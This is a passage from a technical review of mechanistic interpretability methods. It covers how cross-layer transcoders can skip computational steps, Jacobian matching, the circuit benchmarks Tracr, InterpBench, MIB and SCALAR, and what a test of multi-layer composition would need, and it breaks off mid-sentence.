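If early features replace later ones in a cross-layer transcoder, more features should be active in the early layers. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and single-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer, and aimed for an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The single-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance does not come from GPT-2's activations alone.

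The pattern is weaker in a larger model. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports results for Qwen3-8B-Base, where training could freely allocate a total of 360 active features per token across 36 layers. The number of active features per layer peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, and across layers 5 to 27 it closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct. A JumpReLU version peaked in the same layer. Its penalty depended only on the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors added no penalty, and the incentive to use early features should have been at least as strong as in GPT-2. Some of the imbalance remained, since layer 3 received 13.8 features although the early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Features from earlier layers partly reconstructed the outputs of the last few layers.

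Lange and colleagues then compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using a cross-layer transcoder and a set of single-layer transcoders that others had trained. They report using 60 prompts in their description of the method, divided equally between memorised passages, prompts they wrote and random sentences from the internet, but 45 in the caption of the results. They added up the positive edge weights from features in each layer and calculated what fraction of the total came from the first layer, the first two, and so on. This fraction grew roughly linearly with the number of layers for the single-layer transcoders, whereas nearly all the weight came from the first two layers for the cross-layer transcoder.

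The difference is striking, but even an accurate cross-layer transcoder would produce some of it. The count assigns each feature to the layer where it reads from the residual stream, even if it writes most of its output twenty layers later. A feature that correctly merges a long series of amplifying layers therefore counts as an early feature. The two sets of transcoders also came from different training runs, so the comparison is less controlled than the one in GPT-2.

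The software-licence example shows how the choice of transcoder can change an explanation. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT licence, Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". In the graph from single-layer transcoders, two groups of late features produce this answer. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Lange and colleagues concluded that the model uses its general knowledge of grammar, with some memorised corrections. The cross-layer graph also has features that promote forms of "sell", but they connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify tokens or are active almost everywhere. A reader of that graph would conclude that the model had only memorised the licence.

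The verb-list features seem to be real. They became active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Reversing their output at moderate strength (−0.7 times its normal value) changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder.

All of this evidence is indirect because nobody knows which steps Gemma takes. Steering the verb-list features shows that they can affect the form of the verb, but not that the model needs them to predict "sell" here. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use a lookup, in which case the cross-layer graph is right and the single-layer transcoders have added a step. Models may also combine a chain with a shortcut. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes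 a graph of Gemma-2-2B for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", with a path through "Texas" features as well as paths straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a direct edge alone doesn't show whether the transcoder has skipped a step.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the problem when they introduced attribution graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their single-layer transcoders found "Copenhagen" features that activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph collapsed the repeated "Copenhagen" features into the first layer and no longer showed this mutual reinforcement. They wrote that if the reinforcement happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful.

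### Would other inputs expose the shortcut?

Discussing these results, one reader argued that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The toy transcoder had seen all 16 binary inputs, so the reader asked for a test on other numbers. Lange agreed that this would be interesting, and thought it might be related to an unexplained finding that cross-layer transcoders do badly on memorised sequences, which ought to be the easiest. He considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than accuracy on new inputs, though, because two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

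Our hand-written shortcut supports his point. It agrees with the last neuron exactly as long as all four inputs lie between −1 and 1. For example, $(0.9,-0.9,-0.9,0.9)$ gives $e=h=0.8$ and $i=0.6$, and the shortcut gives $3.6-3=0.6$. It fails only outside that range. At $(2,-1,0,0)$, the original has $e=2$ and $i=1$, but every lookup feature is 0. A test on fractional inputs within the original range would therefore find no error, even though the shortcut skips a step. Removing $e$ through $h$ would reveal the skipped step on the first input we tried. The trained transcoder has different features and might fail at smaller input values.

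Another reader pointed out that a one-layer network can compute the same function, and asked why it matters whether the transcoder shows two steps. Lange replied that a transcoder is meant to explain how the original model solved the task, and that model used two steps. That seems right to us if someone wants to predict the effects of interventions on the model, as in the example above. The same reader thought the licence case might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange answered that the training loss encourages such omissions, and that more case studies were in progress. The loss does give a reason to expect more omissions, but a single example can't show how common they are.

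### Memorising what the model did not memorise

A transcoder can also be unfaithful within a single layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical copies of one point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$. The transcoder acquired an extra feature that responds to $p$ and writes $p$:

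$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three inputs stopped responding to $p$. The original network treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not. Sparsity is again the reason, because one memorised feature replaces the three neurons that are active on $p$ in the original. In Olah's experiments, the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty determined whether such a feature appeared.

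For example, with $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the memorised feature has activation $3-2=1$ at $p$ and gives the correct output, $(1,1,1)$ in the first three positions. If the first input is lowered to 0.9, the network outputs $(0.9,1,1)$, but the memorised feature outputs $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$ because its three outputs all depend on the same sum.

The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, detects this at $p$ itself. For the first three positions,

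$$J_{\text{network}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{memorised}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians. Computing the full matrices would be expensive, so he multiplied both by random vectors $v$ and compared the results, which gives the same penalty on average up to a constant:

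$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2\;\propto\;\mathbb E_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v-J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2$$

This Jacobian matching removed the memorised feature, although the ordinary features for the repeated point remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the results very preliminary and describes two difficulties. A transcoder can imitate the right derivatives with barely active features that have large weights, which add little to the sparsity penalty. If the original layer is in superposition, its Jacobian also contains small terms from the other features that share its neurons, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

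In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of an MLP layer and its replacement in an 18-layer model. The similarity appeared to fall as transcoders got larger. A transcoder's Jacobian can't have a rank higher than the number of its active features. Their alternative, which switches on a few low-rank matrices instead of single directions, matched the MLP's Jacobian more closely at the same sparsity, and the match was more stable as the replacement grew.

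Jacobian matching can miss a skipped step if it compares only the derivatives of the network's final output with respect to its input. In the XOR network, at the input in our table, the derivatives with respect to $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are $(1,-1,-1,1)$, and the hand-written shortcut has the same ones. Comparing the second layer's derivatives with respect to its own input would reveal the error. They are 1 for each of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ in the original, but 0 in the transcoder, which has no active second-layer features. Olah tested the method only on a single layer.

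### Changing the penalty

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy to try first is to add up the decoder norms for the separate layers, $\sum_\ell\|d^{\,\ell}\|$, so that writing to $N$ layers counts $N$ times as much as writing to one. The crosscoder loss in a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread already does this. Lange and colleagues had not trained a cross-layer transcoder with this change.

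Hansen reported one informal trial on Qwen 3, in which summing the norms made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. It also widened the range of decoder norms, which made the constant inside tanh harder to set. He suggested that a separate penalty on decoder norms might help. He gave no figures and did not test whether the transcoder skipped fewer steps.

The tanh may explain the weak effect. In the earlier example, summing the norms raises the penalty for one feature that writes to two layers from 0.89 to $\tanh(2)=0.96$, which is still much smaller than the 1.52 for two separate features. Applying tanh to each layer's norm before adding would make the two penalties equal in this example, but it would also remove the advantage of merging features that several layers actually compute together.

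Other proposals have similar drawbacks. Penalising an uneven spread of active features could produce spurious features for a layer that does very little. Allowing each feature to write only to nearby layers would prevent long jumps and greatly reduce computation. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers needs about 400 sets of decoder vectors instead of 3,240. But the shortcut in the XOR network jumps only from the first layer to the second, so a window of five would still allow it. Lange and colleagues also suggest rewarding features whose activity tracks that of the model's neurons in the same layer. This targets the intermediate steps more directly, but they had not tested it either.

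## What do circuit benchmarks check about connections between components?

Lange and colleagues could recognise their transcoder's shortcut because they had built the XOR network and knew its steps. Nobody knows the steps of an ordinary language model that well, so methods for finding circuits are hard to check. Three projects give researchers a common basis for testing these methods. Tracr compiles programs into transformers, InterpBench contains transformers trained to carry out a chosen circuit, and MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods mainly on ordinary language models.

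### A transformer compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. Operations on a single position become MLP layers. To move information between positions, a program selects pairs of positions by comparing two variables, then averages a third variable over the selected positions. The compiler turns the selection into an attention head's QK matrix and the averaging into its OV matrix.

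One of the programs sorts a list of distinct numbers. For the list 3, 1, 2, the first attention and MLP layers count how many numbers are smaller than each entry, which gives 2, 0, 1. A head in the second attention layer then uses each entry's position as the query, its count as the key and its number as the value. Position 0 attends to the entry whose count is 0 and copies the number 1. The first MLP layer's output therefore enters the head's keys, as in K-composition.

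Tracr gives each variable its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others and reserved for it throughout the network. So for each connection we know which component writes the variable, which component reads it, which subspace carries it and which of the reader's inputs uses it. Neither of the other projects provides such complete ground truth. But Tracr has no built-in score, so researchers have to decide how to compare an explanation with the program.

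Compiled models are also very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, they have no layer normalisation, and no two variables share a dimension. A method that reads connections from the weights encounters no interference in them, so its success is weak evidence of how well it would work on GPT-2. Lindner and colleagues therefore also compressed compiled models by training a single projection through which every layer reads and writes, while keeping the other weights fixed. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and put less important ones in superposition.

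### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted known circuits in more realistic weights. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 of them to carry out RASP programs and one to carry out a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Training pairs each component of the specified circuit $H$ with a part of the new network $L$. It then runs both on a base input $b$ while giving the paired components their activations from another input $s$. Two losses shape the result:

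$$\mathcal L_{\text{match}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(H_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\,L_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\,L_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $V$ is a component of the circuit, $\Pi(V)$ is its partner in the network, $U$ is a spare component of the network (one with no partner), and $y_b$ is the correct output. The second loss is new. Suppose the network should compute $3x+2$ and the right component does so, but two spare components write $x$ and $-x$. They cancel, so the output is correct and the first loss is zero, but patching one of them changes the output, which the second loss penalises. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the second loss, some spare components had large effects on the output.

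The 16 main models reached 100 percent accuracy on both kinds of intervention. This is strong evidence that the right components matter on the task's inputs, but weaker evidence about the connections between them. Both losses compare only the final output, so they do not test which route a component's output takes or whether it enters the next head's query, key or value. In the indirect-object model, each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer. The second loss also patches only one spare component at a time, so in principle it could miss two spares that back each other up. Gupta and colleagues add that each model performs only one task and so has too few features to show superposition.

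When the circuit is known, researchers can count a method's mistakes. On the 16 main models, ACDC, which deletes edges with small patching effects, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier work had not shown such a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but a version of it that averages gradients over several inputs came close to ACDC.

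### Scoring circuits of many sizes

MIB's circuit track uses four tasks: indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Entrants submit either importance scores or a series of circuits of different sizes. The benchmark replaces everything outside a circuit $C$ with its values on a fixed counterfactual input, then measures $m$, the logit difference between the correct answer and the counterfactual's answer. With $N$ for the full network and $\varnothing$ for the network with everything replaced, *MIB* defines faithfulness as

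$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer. Two metrics then combine the results over all sizes, where $k$ is the proportion of edges in the circuit $C_k$:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

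The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far their performance is from the model's, so 0 is best.

Suppose we test circuits with 0, 20 and 100 percent of the edges. Method A's circuits have faithfulness 0, 1.5 and 1, and method B's have 0, 0.9 and 1. Averaging neighbouring values and weighting by the distance between sizes gives

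$$\mathrm{CPR}_A=0.2(0.75)+0.8(1.25)=1.15,\qquad \mathrm{CPR}_B=0.2(0.45)+0.8(0.95)=0.85$$

$$\mathrm{CMD}_A=0.2(0.75)+0.8(0.25)=0.35,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}_B=0.2(0.55)+0.8(0.05)=0.15$$

Method A wins on CPR, because its 20 percent circuit outperforms the model, and method B wins on CMD for the same reason.

Both metrics give little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 1 percent of the edges, and everything with 2 percent or more, would still have a CMD of about 0.014. The best methods score between 0.01 and 0.03 on the indirect-object task, so we cannot tell from their scores whether they found a circuit small enough for a person to read. By contrast, a method that recovered nothing with half the edges would have a CMD of 0.75, and random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75.

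To compare circuits made of different units, the benchmark converts them all to a weighted number of edges:

$$|C|=\sum_{(u,v)\in C}\frac{|N_u\cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

The fraction is the share of component $u$'s output dimensions that the circuit keeps. A component with 100 outgoing edges counts as 100 edges if we keep all its dimensions and as 25 if we keep a quarter of them. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it chose edges but 0.38 when it chose output dimensions, each of which includes all its outgoing edges.

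The benchmark also includes a model in the style of InterpBench, whose circuit is known. Methods are scored on this model by the probability that they rank a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. The best method reached 0.81 and random edge scores gave 0.44, but patching every edge exactly gave only 0.28. Exact patching also did badly on Qwen, where its CMD on indirect objects was 0.49, compared with 0.02 on GPT-2. *MIB*'s explanation is that exact patching is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many together.

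### A variable in a subspace

MIB's second track tests claims about where a model stores a particular variable. For example, someone who adds 17 and 25 by hand carries a one. An entrant proposes a set of directions in the model's activations that might hold the carry, and the benchmark replaces their values with those from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the proposal is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such pairs on which the output changes as predicted.

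Distributed alignment search usually did best of the methods in the original comparison. Features from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than the activation vector's ordinary dimensions, though many researchers had expected them to be better units. No method gave convincing evidence of a carry variable. Gemma was at chance and Llama averaged 54 percent over the layers, so these models may not have one.

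For the indirect-object task, this track involves locating the name and position signals in the four S-inhibition heads. When *MIB* assigns signals to whole heads, the best fit to the model's behaviour has position in L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6 and the name in L8H10. L8H10 may carry both signals, which would reconcile this result with that of Merullo and colleagues, who moved attention from one position to another through that head. Letting distributed alignment search choose directions inside the heads reduces the error of the fit from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name.

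A high score in this track shows that changing a subspace has the predicted effect, but not which component wrote the information or which one reads it.

### Which connections can each benchmark distinguish?

| | Tracr | InterpBench | MIB, circuits | MIB, variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Programs and compiled models | 86 models with specified circuits | Tasks, input pairs, ordinary models and one specified circuit | Tasks, input pairs and proposed variables |
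| Scored | No built-in score | Choice of circuit | Choice of edges, components or output dimensions | Choice of location and subspace |
| Counts as correct | Agreement with the program | Agreement with the specified circuit | High CPR, or CMD near 0; known edges in one model | Output changes as the variable predicts |
| Nodes, edges or paths | All known | Nodes | Edges, with nodes converted to edges | Neither edges nor paths |
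| Separate query, key and value inputs | Yes | No | Not in the definition of an edge or in the scores | No |
| Subspaces | Yes | No | Only ordinary dimensions of a component's output | Yes |

MIB defines an edge by the two components it connects, without specifying which input of the second component receives the signal. Nikankin and colleagues describe MIB's graph as allowing several edges between the same two components, so an entrant could represent the query, key and value inputs separately. However, the published scores do not show whether a method is better at finding Q-, K- or V-composition.

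A circuit in MIB does not have to contain a complete path from the input to the output either. The simplest way to build a circuit is to take the edges with the highest scores, but according to *MIB*, the result often has no such path.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that keeping only the edges listed for an InterpBench circuit can leave out contributions that are present when the whole components run, so they kept every outgoing connection of each listed component. They tested different models from the one in MIB, but their result suggests that a specified circuit is a better reference for checking components than for checking individual edges.

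### The 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight circuit methods in a competition based on MIB. The table gives some of the results for indirect objects from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, measured on inputs the teams had not seen. Each entry lists CMD, then CPR.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients over blended inputs (earlier baseline) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 |
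| Hybrid ensemble of four methods | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 |
| Better edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 |
| Isolating Path Effects | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 |

No method was best on both metrics. The ensemble found circuits that perform the task more strongly, while better edge selection came slightly closer to the model's own performance. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama, better edge selection did worse than ordinary edge attribution patching, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09. The fourth method is the most interesting for claims about composition because it scores complete paths. It did very well on GPT-2, but on Qwen its CMD was closer to that of random circuits (0.72) than to those of the best methods.

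The edge-selection entry also gives a reason to doubt edge scores. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the usual greedy search with integer programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest possible total score. The totals rose substantially, but the circuits hardly became more faithful. With this change and a required minimum share of edges that help the task, the CMD for GPT-2 on public test data fell only from 0.0308 to 0.0294. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the scores don't match the edges' true importance. Interactions between edges could cause such a mismatch, since the total adds up scores estimated one edge at a time.

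One team entered two methods for locating variables, both of which let distributed alignment search use nonlinear functions. On Llama, the simpler method raised the average score for locating the variable for a city's country from 58 to 70 percent, but did not improve the result for the carry variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* warns that a flexible function may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Makelov and colleagues raised the same worry when they found an effective direction in a layer with random weights.

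### Keeping a component or keeping an edge

Suppose a model has ten components in sequence, and each can read from all the earlier ones, which gives 45 possible edges. A proposed circuit runs through components 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, using four edges. If we test it by keeping every outgoing edge of the components that send a signal, we keep 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 = 24 edges, more than half of the total. The test may succeed because of any of the 20 edges outside the circuit, so it is a much weaker test of the wiring than keeping only the four proposed edges.

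This caused the difference of up to 85 percentage points in the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues. MIB avoids the worst of this problem because its weighted count increases with every edge a circuit keeps.

### Different circuits can pass the same test

Even a strict test of edges does not show that a circuit is the only one that can do the task. For example, the copying circuits found with rare and common tokens had different edges but worked on one another's inputs. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the edges found by most of these searches recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. An experiment on subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern.

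These results could mean that the method misses differences in mechanism. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the method found differences in both circuits and behaviour. The negative result for token frequency is therefore fairly convincing for whole components, but it doesn't rule out differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

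Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study that found the same ambiguity in some toy models small enough to search completely. In that study, Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation and found several circuits that met all the usual criteria.

Two further criteria from the original work on the indirect-object circuit address part of this problem. A circuit is complete if removing any set $K$ of its parts has nearly the same effect in the circuit as in the full model, and minimal if every part $v$ matters after the removal of some other parts:

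$$|m(C\setminus K)-m(N\setminus K)|\ \text{small for all } K\subseteq C$$

$$|m(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-m(C\setminus K)|\ \text{large for some } K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}$$

In the earlier example, either of two heads can produce a logit difference of 3 on its own. A circuit with only the first head is faithful and minimal. But if we remove that head from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0 while the full model's stays at 3, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both heads passes all three tests, because each head matters once we remove the other.

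Testing completeness requires trying every subset of the circuit, and a circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. This is why *MIB* has no automatic completeness score for its ordinary models. Its model with a known circuit is a partial substitute, because a method loses points there for ranking true edges low. *MIB* assesses minimality by comparing the faithfulness of different methods' circuits at many sizes.

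### Can a score prefer the worse circuit?

Geng and colleagues ask whether faithfulness would pick the better of two circuits if a search had already found both. They compare circuits of the same size, so neither has an advantage from keeping more of the model. For a circuit $S$, let $p_M$ be the intact model's output probabilities and $p_S$ the circuit's. The faithfulness score on one set of prompts and the measure of behaviour on another are

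$$F(S)=-\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M\,\|\,p_S),\qquad Q(S)=\text{share of answers that match the intact model's}$$

A pair is misranked if one circuit has the higher $F$ and the other has the higher $Q$. (For one task, completing a range of years, $Q$ counts answers that make sense instead of answers that match.)

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues altered known circuits by swapping some of their parts for others. When they replaced signals outside each circuit with values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of pairs of altered circuits on four tasks in ordinary language models. The rate was 0.7 to 16.3 percent on ten InterpBench tasks, and 13.2 to 24.4 percent among circuits that four automated methods had found in the ordinary models.

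Part of this disagreement arises because faithfulness compares probabilities and $Q$ compares answers. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that swaps these probabilities has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 from the model but gives the other answer. A circuit that gives "Mary" 0.9 has a divergence of 0.49 but gives the same answer. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness and the second on $Q$, and it isn't obvious that the first is the worse explanation. Some misrankings are also tiny. When an altered circuit for indirect objects scores better on faithfulness than the published one, the average loss in $Q$ is 0.33 percentage points. A single answer changes $Q$ by that much, since there are 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values for each.

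These objections do not account for all the results. Geng and colleagues counted the misranked pairs of altered circuits in which the preferred circuit was at least 5 percentage points worse, and found 333 in the ordinary models and 1,138 in InterpBench. The misranking rate also depended heavily on the replacement values. On the task of completing a range of years, it was 4.4 percent with values from other prompts but 53.4 percent with zeros, and in the misranked pairs the preferred circuit was on average about 26 points worse. This supports MIB's decision to use values from counterfactual inputs.

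Geng and colleagues think that faithfulness partly measures how well a circuit works despite the replaced signals. They chose 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the intact model's signals, which reversed 96 of them. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to those errors, but the cases were not a random sample, so the 96 reversals do not show how many misrankings have this cause. $Q$ also comes from circuits that receive replaced signals, and it measures answers, so a circuit could score well on it while passing information along a route that the intact model does not use.

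## What would a test of multi-layer composition need to contain?

A method scores well on MIB by ranking the right edges highly, but two networks with the same edges can send signals along different paths. Suppose component B receives signals from A and X and sends signals to C and Y. In one network, A's signal goes through B to C, and X's goes through B to Y. In another, A's signal goes through B to Y, and X's goes through B to C. Both networks have the same four edges (A to B, X to B, B to C and B to Y), so we can't tell them apart even with a perfect list of edges.

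### The same edges, wired two ways

Let $a$ and $x$ be the strengths of the signals from A and X. B writes two numbers into separate subspaces. C reads the first number and Y reads the second:

$$B_{\text{straight}}(a,x)=(a,\,x),\qquad B_{\text{crossed}}(a,x)=(x,\,a)$$

The model's output is the sum of what C and Y read. On the clean input, $a=x=1$ and the output is 2. On the counterfactual input, both signals are 0. The table gives the output after each patch.

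| What we patch | Straight network | Crossed network |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four edges | 1 | 1 |
| Path A to B to C | 1 | 2 |
| Path A to B to Y | 2 | 1 |
| Path X to B to C | 2 | 1 |
| Path X to B to Y | 1 | 2 |

Patching whole paths distinguishes the two networks, whereas patching single edges or keeping only the four edges gives the same results in both. For the path from A through B to C, we recompute B with A's counterfactual signal and send the result only to C, while Y receives B's clean output. C's input changes only if B passes A's signal to C.

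We could also follow the signal through B's subspaces by lowering $a$ alone and checking which of B's two output numbers falls. The two networks differ in how B connects its inputs to its outputs. C and Y read the same subspaces in both networks, so knowing which subspaces they read is not enough to tell the networks apart.

Geng and colleagues compare circuits by their edges because a list of components cannot distinguish circuits that connect the same components differently. A list of edges is also ambiguous when several paths share a component, because it doesn't show which incoming signal leads to which outgoing one. The number of possible pairings grows quickly. If five signals enter a component and five leave it, the same ten edges fit 120 pairings.

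A test of composition should therefore check that a method finds the right subspace, the right input of the reader and the right path, still works when signals share dimensions, and handles redundant routes correctly. None of Tracr, InterpBench and MIB scores all five. We inferred these requirements from the evidence so far, as well as the scoring rules and controls below, except where we name a published source.

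### The right subspace

Suppose the true channel has $k$ dimensions and a method reports a subspace with $m$ dimensions. Let the columns of $U$ and $\hat U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two. We can then calculate

$$\text{share found}=\frac{\|U^\top\hat U\|_F^2}{k},\qquad \text{share correct}=\frac{\|U^\top\hat U\|_F^2}{m}$$

If the channel has two dimensions and the method reports ten that include both, it has found the whole channel, but only 20 percent of the reported dimensions are correct. A successful method scores close to 1 on both the share of the channel it finds and the share of its reported dimensions that are correct. Patching the reported subspace should also affect the reader as much as patching the true channel does.

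The test network should contain a disconnected direction and a dormant direction as decoys, based on the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. A method fails if it reports either direction or a mixture of the two. The test should also include the control with random weights that Makelov and colleagues published.

### The right input of the reader

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a trained circuit that shows why we need to separate keys from values. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. (A node here is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight.)

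In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal in its key, to find the opening mark, and the second in its value, to copy the kind of mark. A diagram with one edge from the MLP layer to the head would not show that the head uses the two signals differently.

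If the description is correct, replacing the head's value with the value from a string opened by the other mark should make the model close the string with the wrong mark. Replacing the key in the same way should change little, because the key signal is positive for both marks. To test the key, we need a counterfactual with no quotation mark at that position.

A method succeeds if it identifies which input receives each signal and predicts the effect of patching each input alone. The controls should include pairs of networks that behave alike but use different inputs, such as one induction circuit that uses K-composition and another that uses Q-composition. They should also include a signal that the softmax cancels, which the method should not report as a used connection.

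### The right path

A planted network can be small enough for us to patch every path. With four layers of three components each, there are only $4^4=256$ paths, counting those that skip layers. A successful method ranks the paths the network uses above false paths made entirely of real edges. It must do this in both the straight and the crossed network, because a method that always chose the same pairing would be right in one of them.

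The test needs a separate control for explanations that skip steps. In the XOR network, a method should report the intermediate results and predict what happens when we remove them. The test should also include components that combine their inputs instead of passing them on separately. If B computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+x-1)$, its output is 1 when $a$ and $x$ are both 1 and 0 when either is 0, so a method that reports two independent paths through B is wrong.

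A path test could use another circuit from Gao and colleagues, which tracks in two steps whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the position of `set()`, where the variable gets its value. A later head uses the copied name as a key to find that position, then copies the type to the end of the text. Changing the copied name only in the later head's key should stop that head from finding the type. If the type still reaches the end of the text, the proposed path is incomplete or another route can replace it.

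The test should compare wrong explanations with one another as well as with the right one, because a search usually has to choose among imperfect candidates. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues found that no altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the known one. But when they compared altered circuits of equal size, faithfulness misranked 4.5 percent of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts and 18.2 percent when they were zeros.

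### Few connections or correct connections?

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how few connections between learned features are needed. It trains sparse autoencoders at two places in a model and estimates how strongly each earlier feature affects each later one. It then keeps only the strongest connections and recomputes each later feature from the earlier features still connected to it. The score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against the number of connections kept, so lower is better.

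SCALAR would give our straight and crossed networks the same score, because each needs two connections between the features before B and those after it, even though the connections differ. SCALAR ranks connections by their estimated effects, which would distinguish the two networks, so a benchmark could score those effects against a known answer. As published, SCALAR also sums all routes between two features, so it does not show which head carried a signal or whether the signal entered a query, key or value.

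The result also depends on how we count possible connections. Fillingham and colleagues designed autoencoders that reuse features from earlier layers. Across the transformer blocks of a small model, these scored 63 percent better than standard ones when the area was divided by the number of possible connections, but 29 percent worse without that division. Reusing features gives later layers larger dictionaries, and so more possible connections. Neither score measures whether the model uses the connections that remain.

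### Signals that share dimensions

A method tested on the compressed Tracr models of Lindner and colleagues must separate overlapping signals, which is unnecessary for the original compiled models. One model, which calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", works as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. With 8 dimensions, the variables the program needs mostly have their own dimensions, while the codes for token positions overlap.

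Compression can also make the original labels wrong. A compressed model that sorts numbers is almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs have a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model, even though training penalised such differences. The compiled model uses a separate dimension for each possible target position, whereas the compressed model seems to store the position as a number along a single dimension. If we kept the old labels, we would mark a method wrong for finding the encoding the model uses. After compression, we should swap each variable's value between inputs and keep only models that respond as the program predicts.

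A different approach packs many known circuits into one network. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) proposed a way to do this, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects its calculation of how errors spread through several layers. The corrected version copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network. Any two neurons from different circuits share at most one neuron of the large network, so averaging over the copies recovers the signal with limited interference.

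Suppose there are $T$ circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, in a network with $D$ neurons per layer, and $z$ circuits are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, the typical error in an active circuit at layer $\ell$ is

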